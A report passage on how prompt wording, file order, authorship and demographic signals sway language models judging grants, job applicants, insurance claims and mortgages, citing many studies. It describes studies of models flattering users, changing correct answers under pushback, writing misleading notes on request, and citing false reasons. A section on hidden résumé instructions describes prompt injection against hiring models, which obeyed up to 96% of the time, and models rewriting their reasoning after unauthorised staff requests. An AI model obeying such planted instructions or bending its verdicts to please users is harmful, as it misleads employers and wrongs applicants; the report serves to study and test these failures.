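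But ChatGPT may simply have answered a broad question literally. NEH staff had considered whether each grant *promoted* DEI, whereas Fox asked whether it *related at all* to DEI. A history of slavery has something to do with race even if it doesn't promote any modern policy, so a careful person could have answered N/A to the first question and yes to the second. Much of the disagreement between the staff and ChatGPT may come from the difference between the questions, and leaving DEI undefined would have increased it.

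The prompt also didn't say which answer Fox wanted. ChatGPT might have picked up a pattern if he pasted hundreds of descriptions into a single conversation, but it couldn't have if he submitted each one separately.

Many of ChatGPT's rationales read like praise from a grant officer looking for projects to support, which also counts against the idea that its answers were tailored to please Fox. It described the Chinese American veterans project as "in line with the principles of DEI" and commended a museum of metalwork for "promoting understanding and inclusivity". If these answers were tailored to the user, they seem to have been tailored to someone who favoured DEI.

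OpenAI's best-known episode of sycophancy can't explain the answers either. In late April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. Fox finished his spreadsheet more than a month before that update came out.

The format he required may have made the weak answers worse. A language model produces text in order, so a model that must begin with "Yes" or "No" gives its answer before it has written any explanation. If it starts with "Yes" for an edition of Roman laws, the next few words have to connect Roman law with DEI. Asking for the explanation first and allowing "unclear" as an answer might have prevented some of the strangest results.

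### How to test the prompt

Researchers could settle much of this by running the same 1,162 descriptions through several versions of the prompt. They would need to use separate conversations and repeat each version a few times, because answers can vary at random. Ideally, they would use the same model as Fox, since a newer one could behave differently.

| Change to the prompt | Result that would suggest sycophancy | Result that would suggest a literal reading |
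|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Is this project related or unrelated to DEI?" | Fewer yeses, even among grants with an obvious link to DEI | Fewer yeses, mainly among grants with a faint link |
| Reversed: "Is this project entirely unrelated to DEI?" | Yes to both this and the original question for the same grant | Opposite answers to the two questions |
| Defined: DEI means programs that give particular groups better access to jobs, education or funding | Many yeses remain for projects outside the definition | Most yeses disappear for projects outside the definition |
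| Stated preference: the original question, plus "I'm hoping to keep as many of these grants as possible" | Many answers change | Few answers change |

The neutral version is the least informative, because removing "at all" makes the question narrower as well as less leading. The reversed version, which asks whether a project is entirely unrelated to DEI, is better. A project can't be both related and entirely unrelated to DEI, so a model that answers yes to both questions is following the wording of the questions instead of the description. If it answers yes to the original question for 65 of 100 grants and yes to the reversed question for 45 of them, at least 10 grants must have received contradictory answers, because the yes answers total 110.

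Even contradictory answers can have a cause other than sycophancy. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could reverse the advice. A model that tended to say "yes" would look sycophantic in the reversed test even if it wasn't. Researchers could check for this by asking the model to choose between "related" and "unrelated" and changing which option comes first.

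The version with a stated preference is the cleanest test of sycophancy because it changes only the user's wishes. A change in the answers would not prove that ChatGPT was sycophantic towards Fox, who stated no preference. But if stating a preference barely changed the answers, a much fainter hint would be unlikely to have produced hundreds of them.

### Experiments on leading questions and stated preferences

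Controlled experiments suggest that Fox could have used much more leading wording. Parikh's study of everyday choices, described earlier, showed that a stated preference alone can change a model's answer. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with statements and varied how sure the user sounded. The models were substantially more sycophantic in reply to statements, and more so when the user sounded more certain. First-person statements, such as "I believe", also had a stronger effect.

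That evidence suggests that an adjuster who types "I'm convinced this claim is inflated" runs a greater risk of a sycophantic answer than one who asks whether it is. Dubois and colleagues also found that a simple step, having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering, reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

In *ELEPHANT*, a study of how models protect a user's self-image, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) described moral conflicts to 11 models from the viewpoint of each person involved. In 48% of cases, the models told whichever side was asking that they were not in the wrong. In a dispute over an insurance claim, the insurer and the policyholder could each describe the accident to a language model and both come away believing that a neutral party had agreed with them.

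A person who objects to a model's answer can also change it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) put mathematical and medical questions to three models and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58% of cases, moving to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in 15%. A claims reviewer who challenges a model's recommendation may therefore be correcting a mistake or introducing one, and can't tell which from the model's agreement.

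The experiment closest to writing refusal letters is about medicines. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write notes telling people to switch from one drug to another because of newly discovered side effects. The two drugs were the same substance under its brand and generic names. The models could match the names when asked, but some still wrote the misleading note every time. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, the stronger models refused most of the requests.

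An insurer creates much the same situation if it tells a model to "explain why this treatment is not medically necessary". The instruction assumes the conclusion, so the model may write the explanation even if it could have recognised the treatment as necessary. An employer does the same by asking why a candidate is unsuitable. Both could first ask whether the criteria are met, allow the model to answer yes, and request a letter only afterwards.

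Apart from the job offers in Parikh's study, the experiments did not resemble the decisions that insurers, employers and lenders make. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested in 2025. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a real claims or hiring system, but the same methods can be used to test one.

In the broken-hip case, for example, an insurer might ask its model, "Is there any reason this patient could recover at home?" The answer is yes, because she can walk fifty metres with a frame. But asking for "any reason" sets such a low bar that the answer would be yes for a great many patients, just as so many grants related "at all" to DEI. A fairer prompt would ask which facts in the file support a stay in a nursing facility and which count against it. The model would then be more likely to mention the stairs on page 31.

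The insurer could run both prompts on a few hundred old files and have physicians review the ones where the recommendation changed. If the first prompt led to 35 recommended denials per 100 files and the second to 20, the wording alone would account for the difference of 15 per 100, and the physicians could say which of those patients had needed the care. The insurer would also have to keep a copy of every prompt it used. Fox's question is known only because the government had to give the court the spreadsheet where it was saved.

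## How wording, order and authorship change a model's verdict

Besides merit, a model's verdict on an applicant can change with the employer's question, the order of the résumés and the résumé's prose style. That style increasingly depends on which AI model helped the applicant write it. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on hiring, because researchers can easily produce résumés that differ in only one respect.

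### Whether rankings track qualifications

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested how well models rank candidates when the right answer is known. Starting from 186 job advertisements, they used language models to write résumés with exactly the qualifications a job required, then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing required qualifications. The better résumé in each pair had every relevant qualification that the other had and at least one more, so the right choice did not depend on a recruiter's taste. Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose.

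| Model | Chose the better résumé, one qualification apart | Chose the better résumé, three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Each range covers two sets of résumés, one from Claude and one from Gemini. Most models rarely missed a difference of three qualifications, but even the best often missed a difference of one.

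Most of the failures were refusals to choose. In 1,000 pairs of candidates who differ by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 at its lower rate would fail 130 times. About 7% of its errors were choices of the weaker candidate, so it would choose that candidate about nine times and decline to choose about 120 times. Hiring software that must return a ranked list has to order those 120 pairs anyway, so something other than qualifications may determine the order.

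The models should also have declined to choose between equally qualified candidates. Most models picked one in more than 10% of cases, sometimes giving a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had much the same format. When the researchers repeated the main test with real résumés from an online forum, accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average. Newer and larger models generally did better, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but in a pool of several hundred applicants, many will be only one qualification apart.

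### The order of the files

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether the order of the résumés affects such close comparisons. Their November 2026 audit covered 14 jobs in India, including software engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they had a language model write a résumé that just met the requirements, then made 14 variants by adding or removing up to three qualifications, for 210 résumés in total. Fifteen specialists reviewed the material, and their agreement with the intended ranking averaged 81%. Four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then judged the résumés in several ways.

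All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it appeared second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it appeared first. The models could also declare a tie, so this doesn't prove Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker résumé had the better chance when it appeared second. When the models compared four résumés, the strongest was most likely to win, but its chances were best when it appeared last.

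If a model favors the second résumé it reads, hiring software that compares applicants in alphabetical order would give Baker an advantage over Adams every time, and neither of them would know. The employer could run each comparison in both orders and pass the pair to a recruiter if the winner changed. That takes only two runs for two résumés, but four résumés compared at once have 24 possible orders, and fifty have far too many to try.

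Scoring each résumé separately avoids the problem. In the audit, scores out of 100 also responded more reliably to changes in qualifications than yes-or-no decisions did. MiniMax-M3 gave one software engineer's résumé an average score of 72. The score fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 after they added three preferred ones. But when they requested a yes-or-no decision on whether to shortlist the candidate, the output was yes for every version every time.

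The same score can mean different things from different models. The cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3 would therefore usually shortlist a candidate it scored at 65, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually would not. An employer that switched models but kept its old cut-off could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

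Another option is to ask the model about each qualification separately, which gives a recruiter something specific to check. The models reliably detected qualifications that the researchers had added, but they were less reliable at detecting missing ones. After the researchers removed three requirements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the gaps and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

Insurers and lenders usually judge files one at a time, so the order of applicants probably matters less to them than to employers or organisations that run grant competitions.

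### Models that prefer their own writing

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equally good text by people or other models. It could affect many applicants, because job seekers now write résumés with the same few models that employers use to read them.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured self-preference with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had nine models each write a new one from the rest of the text, within the usual length of a human summary. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the human one, shown in random order, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job description.

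A model might choose its own summary because it is better written. To account for this, the researchers adjusted statistically for length, tone, sentence structure and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the larger models still showed self-preference of 67% to 82%. The researchers also recruited 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models they checked against these judgements favoured their own summaries even when the raters preferred the human-written ones.

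These percentages are the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. GPT-4o's 82% means that it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one about nine times. Some of this gap may still reflect better writing, because the statistical adjustment covers only features that software can measure and each rater saw only 30 pairs.

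The models had a weaker and less consistent preference for their own work over other models' work. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, 30 times each. In every run, five candidates appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the evaluating model, and the model chose four of the ten versions for interview. An unbiased model would have picked two versions of each kind on average. They report that candidates who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

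If the 60% is a relative increase, the model-written versions would get about 2.5 of the four places. But the researchers also use "more likely" to mean the difference between two selection rates, and a difference of 60 percentage points would get those versions 3.5 places. Either would be a large advantage, given that the candidates' careers are identical.

The researchers tried two fixes. They told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and they separately took a majority vote among the original model and two very small ones that showed little self-preference.

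| Model | Self-preference without a fix | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote more than halved self-preference in all three models, but the instruction did so only in LLaMA. The vote may select weaker candidates, though, because the two small models can outvote the large one. In the test by Castleman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than either of these small models, chose the better résumé in only about two-thirds of the closest pairs. An employer that adopted the vote would need to check that it still found the best candidates.

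The study was still a working paper in June 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026). The models it tested are now at least about two years old, and its shortlists were simulated. In the main test, the models saw only two short summaries, which left out nearly everything a real employer would consider.

In a more recent experiment, models that scored whole applications favoured their own cover letters only slightly, if at all. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the candidates, producing 414,000 evaluations in all. When the scoring models saw both the CV and the letter, the strongest self-preference was about 0.2 points on a ten-point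 scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. Adding the CV weakened their shared preference for letters from certain models, which made self-preference more prominent. Every letter came from a model, so the experiment didn't test the much larger preference for model-written over human text that Xu and colleagues found.

The scoring models also rated letters in similar ways, giving higher scores to those that stayed close to the job advertisement and were easy to read. Measurable features of the text explained almost all the differences between the models' letters, which suggests that the scoring models were responding to style rather than authorship itself. Xu and colleagues think models may recognise their own writing, and the partial success of the researchers' instruction gives that explanation some support. If style is the main cause, employers would do better to score the facts in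 the CV separately from the letter.

Small differences in scores can decide who gets the last few places on a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked 50 candidates by their CVs, then gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another. When everyone's letters came from the same model, about two of the top 25 lost their places. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates had letters from a small model that runs free on a laptop, about two more did. Applicants who can't afford a better model are the most likely to lose out, and they have no way to find out that it happened.

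### Hidden instructions in applications

Some applicants put instructions to the employer's model in their documents where a human reader is unlikely to notice them. Duke University and its partners found such instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 résumés from a popular hiring platform, which is the best estimate of how common the practice is (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*). The hiring company Greenhouse also gave The Independent a figure of 1%.

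The staffing firm ManpowerGroup reports a higher figure. It detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). But hidden text isn't always an instruction to a model, and the firm told The Independent that the share among all its résumés was probably in single digits. Even at 1%, an employer with 600 applicants would receive about six such résumés, which could take several interview places if the hidden text worked.

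Roy and colleagues tested whether models follow instructions placed inside a résumé. Without protection, three of the four models often did, and the instructions succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Clearly separating the applicant's text from the employer's instructions could reduce that rate to below 6%, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the résumé's instructions under a safeguard that worked for the other models.

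Employers' own staff can also try to steer the result, such as a recruiter who asks the model to waive a requirement for a friend. When there were no rules about who could make exceptions, the models complied with about 65% of requests from staff who lacked the authority to make them. Compliance fell to about 1% when the system specified who had that authority and separated staff requests from the hiring rules. Three of the four models still carried out every authorised request, so they were not simply refusing everything.

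In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request or instruction reversed the model's decision, the model's recorded assessment or reasons also contained a new error. In one case, the model changed a candidate's requirements from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its explanation to match.

These results come from synthetic résumés and a fixed set of attempts, so they can't predict how often a determined person would succeed against a real employer's system.

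### The same mistake at every employer

A rejected applicant can usually try another employer, who may notice what the last one missed. This is less likely to help if both employers use the same model. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 5% of well-qualified applicants because of a quirk. If ten employers used ten models with unrelated quirks, a well-qualified person who applied to all ten would be wrongly rejected 0.5 times on average, and almost nobody would be wrongly rejected by all ten. If all ten employers used the same model, the average would be the same, but 5% of these applicants would be wrongly rejected by every employer and the rest by none.

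Order effects are partly a matter of luck, because an applicant whose résumé comes first in one employer's comparison may come last in another's. A preference for a certain style of prose is more likely to affect the same person everywhere, and different models may share it. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, the models' rankings of the letters for each candidate had an average correlation of 0.63 when the models were given only the letters, and 0.27 when they were also given the CV.

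The best evidence from real applications concerns predictive models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which assessed applicants through online games. The software recommended against about 42% of applications, which usually meant rejection. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer.

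Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent, each with a 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% received no recommendation, also more than chance would predict. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for only a few jobs, and the researchers estimated that an applicant would need 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

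Some of this agreement may be justified, because a person who is unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. Pymetrics also reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, in which rejections looked independent. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment's designers made the applications about equally appealing, which gave employers less reason to agree on whom to reject.

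The evidence on language models comes from simulations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated employers that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for the same job. With 20 employers choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer interviewed the quarter rated highest by a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model and it ranked consistently, the same quarter would get all the interviews and 75% would get none.

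Using different models therefore helps only partly. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so employers that all bought the best available models could still reject many of the same people.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) traced some of this agreement to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. They had ten models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, using versions of each model from before and after post-training. They counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. The share of candidates shut out rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. If each model's preference were random, the share would be about 1%.

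Much of the increase probably came from the models getting better at recognising the stronger candidate, which is what employers want. But the post-trained models' rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, although the researchers changed only the graduation date to signal age. The models were fairly small and saw short profiles instead of full résumés, so the rates may differ in real hiring.

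Shutting applicants out of first-round interviews doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who find work, because an employer whose first choice takes another job can move down its list. When Kim and colleagues added this to their simulation, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose from several offers. The employers did worse, since they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

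An employer can't detect this problem from its own records, because they don't show where else an applicant was turned down. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard tests to measure how closely different firms' hiring biases match. Regulators would need to know which models and prompts employers use, but employers rarely publish either.

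## How signals of race and gender change a model's verdict

Changing only the name on an application can change a model's verdict. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly for race and gender in hiring and mortgage lending, and their results conflict. Models often treated Black applicants worse in early tests, but in recent ones most models either treat the groups alike or slightly favour Black and female job applicants.

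### How a paired-application test works

The method is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, and others had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks.

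To test a language model in the same way, a researcher might take a job application from a warehouse supervisor and make two copies that differ only in the applicant's name, Greg or Jamal. She gives the model each copy in a separate conversation with the same prompt, and records whether it would offer an interview. A single pair proves little, because the answer may vary at random or depend on those particular names, so she repeats the test with thousands of pairs and many names and jobs.

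Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model accepts both applicants in 500 and rejects both in 440. It accepts only the White-named applicant in 40 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 20. The gap is (40 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or two percentage points in favour of White names. If race made no difference, the 60 split pairs should divide about evenly, and a division at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

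Employers that rank applicants also need to measure whether demographic signals change the ranking. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, designed at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, that tracks changes in rank and in who makes the shortlist as well as changes in score. The test includes unqualified candidates in case a demographic signal promotes one of them. In a trial with 100 candidates, the scores and shortlists stayed within the test's limits, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral versions of the résumés, so a borderline result may not indicate bias.

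### An audit of fourteen hiring models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports one of the largest paired-application tests of language models. The test used 24,024 pairs of candidates, four for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model was prompted to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. A second test compared men and women in 48,048 pairs.

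| Model | Released | Said yes in the race test | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
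| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | No clear gap | 0.53 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | No clear gap | 0.68 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 0.70 for Black names | 0.41 for women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | 0.40 for Black names | No result |
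| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

The audit itself dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which looks like a slip for 2025.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, and none clearly favoured White names. Two of those nine results, for Gemini and Grok, could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of 12 newer models favoured women.

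Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then brought them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names, then 0.61 points in favour of Black names, then no clear gap. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The older generation also consists of only one model, which accepted nearly everyone. The audit is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias has not persisted in later models, but much weaker evidence of a steady trend or its cause.

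A model can be very sensitive to names even when its average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, but favored each race in about half of those pairs. Some of the differences may be random, since even a model's least random setting does not guarantee identical answers. The model also accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, though the prompt was the same, so its results warrant particular caution.

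### Comparison with human employers

The audit copied the design of a field experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

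Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a larger race gap than human employers, whose gap they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The model's gap was about the same as the field experiment's main result of 2.1 points. Among the newer models, only Llama 3.1 8B had a larger race gap than the human employers, and its gap was in the opposite direction.

The same percentage-point gap in rejection rates is a larger relative increase when fewer candidates are rejected. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected only about 9% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points made Black-named candidates roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected. Human employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so a similar gap made Black-named applicants only about 3% more likely to hear nothing.

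Human bias also varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. This variation might shrink if many employers adopted the same model and prompt.

### Earlier tests of hiring

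In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues had models write emails telling named applicants whether they had got a job. In many versions of the task, the models accepted applicants with White names more often than those with Hispanic names. Men with White names had the highest acceptance rate overall and men with Hispanic names the lowest, but the order of the groups changed with the wording of the request.

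Tests of gender have agreed more often. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, a test with real anonymised résumés in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but the models chose men and women about equally for layoffs and evictions. An employer therefore can't assume that a model's gender preference in promotions will also appear in layoffs.

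### A model built for hiring

General-purpose models may also produce unequal results without seeing a name. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine such models with Match Score, a predictive model that the hiring software company Eightfold trained on hiring data. The researchers, who worked for Eightfold, used about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, and removed names and other personal details before any model read the résumés.

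A candidate counted as selected if their score was at or above the model's median. The selection rate of the least-selected group was then divided by that of the most-selected group. Under a US guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact. Match Score's lowest ratio across racial groups was 0.957, while the language models' ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. Match Score was also better at identifying successful candidates. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, it scored the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models.

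Match Score's advantage is large, but the test did not use paired applications. The groups contained different people with different careers, so a low ratio could reflect differences in experience as well as bias. GPT-4o selected 59.3% of Native American candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates, which gives its ratio of 0.774. Its rates for Black and White candidates were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%. The comparison may also have favored Match Score if recruiters saw its scores while deciding whom to interview, because those decisions helped determine which candidates counted as successful.

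Anonymised résumés can still hint at an applicant's demographic group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés that had no names but contained subtle cultural markers. The models tended to rank eight demographic groups in a similar order, and they agreed most when they compared candidates directly without explaining their choices. An employer that removes names should therefore still check whether selection rates differ between groups.

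### Race in mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment on credit, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). In April 2024 they gave all 6,000 versions to GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt stated the applicant's race and listed their income and debts, the loan, the property's value and the state. The model had to return an approval decision and an interest rate.

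GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of the White versions and 87% of the Black versions. The researchers estimated the separate effects of race and credit score with an equation that amounts to this:

Chance of approval (%) = a baseline for each loan + 4.3 × credit score − 8.5 × Black

The equation measures credit scores in standard deviations from the average, each equal to 61 points. "Black" is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one. Being Black therefore reduced the chance of approval by 8.5 percentage points, as much as a drop of about 120 points in credit score (8.5 ÷ 4.3, or about two standard deviations).

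This comparison probably understates how much weight the model gave to race. The figure of 4.3 averages 1.9 for White applicants and 6.7 for Black applicants, whose credit scores mattered far more. By those estimates, a White applicant whose score fell from 790 to 640 would lose less than five percentage points, a smaller penalty than the one for being labelled Black.

The gap was widest for weaker applications, reaching 13.3 points for applicants with a credit score of 654. GPT-4 Turbo also recommended interest rates averaging 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. For a Black applicant with a score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost about $35,700 over 30 years.

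Bowen and colleagues then repeated the test with seven other models.

| Model | White versions approved | Black versions approved | Extra interest for Black applicants, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 97% | 96% | 0.19 |
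| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 84% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 99% | 99% | 0.24 |

Across the models, the average approval penalty was equivalent to 52 points of credit score, less than half of GPT-4 Turbo's 120. The gap shrank between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but grew from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models were not reliably fairer. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the requests about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about White applicants. In a real lending system, that could leave Black applicants waiting for someone to process their files by hand.

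A lender is unlikely to state an applicant's race in a prompt, so the smaller gaps found with indirect signals are a better guide to what might happen in practice. When the researchers replaced the stated race with distinctively Black or White names, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10. When they used cities with large or small Black populations instead, there was no clear approval gap, but the interest gap was 0.06.

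All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and Bowen and colleagues were still presenting the same results in January 2026. A newer study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), suggests that the problem may have diminished. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially distinctive names. They found no racial gap in its approvals or in how strongly it leaned towards approving, and the main results held for two other open-weight models. The fairest comparison is with GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3-point gap for names, which makes the improvement look much smaller than the 8.5-point gap would.

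### Telling the model to be unbiased

Bowen and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could reduce the disparities. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the same 6,000 versions with "You should use no bias in making this decision" added before each question. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score because the model approved more Black applicants, while approvals of White applicants barely changed. The interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

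A more legalistic instruction, to comply with fair lending law, worked less well. It shrank the approval gap by about 70%, from 8.5 points to 2.4. But approvals fell by 4.2 points for White applicants and rose by only 1.9 for Black applicants, so most of the improvement came from turning more White applicants away, which a lender that looked only at the gap could miss.

Leaving out race may be safer than telling a model to ignore it. In another test, the researchers used 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' real credit scores. Without race in the prompt, the model recommended similar interest rates for Black and White borrowers of similar credit quality. With race included, it recommended rates about 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers of similar credit quality. Real lenders showed no clear racial gap in comparable rates, and the two groups fell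 behind on payments about equally often.

### Human and automated mortgage decisions

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data on US mortgage applications to study decisions by lenders and by automated underwriting systems. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. These and other observable risks explained most of the racial difference in refusal rates, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. Some of that gap came from risks missing from the data. In the 2024 working paper, the researchers concluded that unequal treatment played a smaller role than earlier research had suggested.

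GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 8.5 points is therefore at least four times the unexplained gap in real lending, while its gap of 1.3 points for names is about the same size as that unexplained gap. The comparison is rough because the real-world gap could partly reflect legitimate reasons for refusal that the researchers could not see, whereas the two versions of each application in the experiment differed only in the signal of race.

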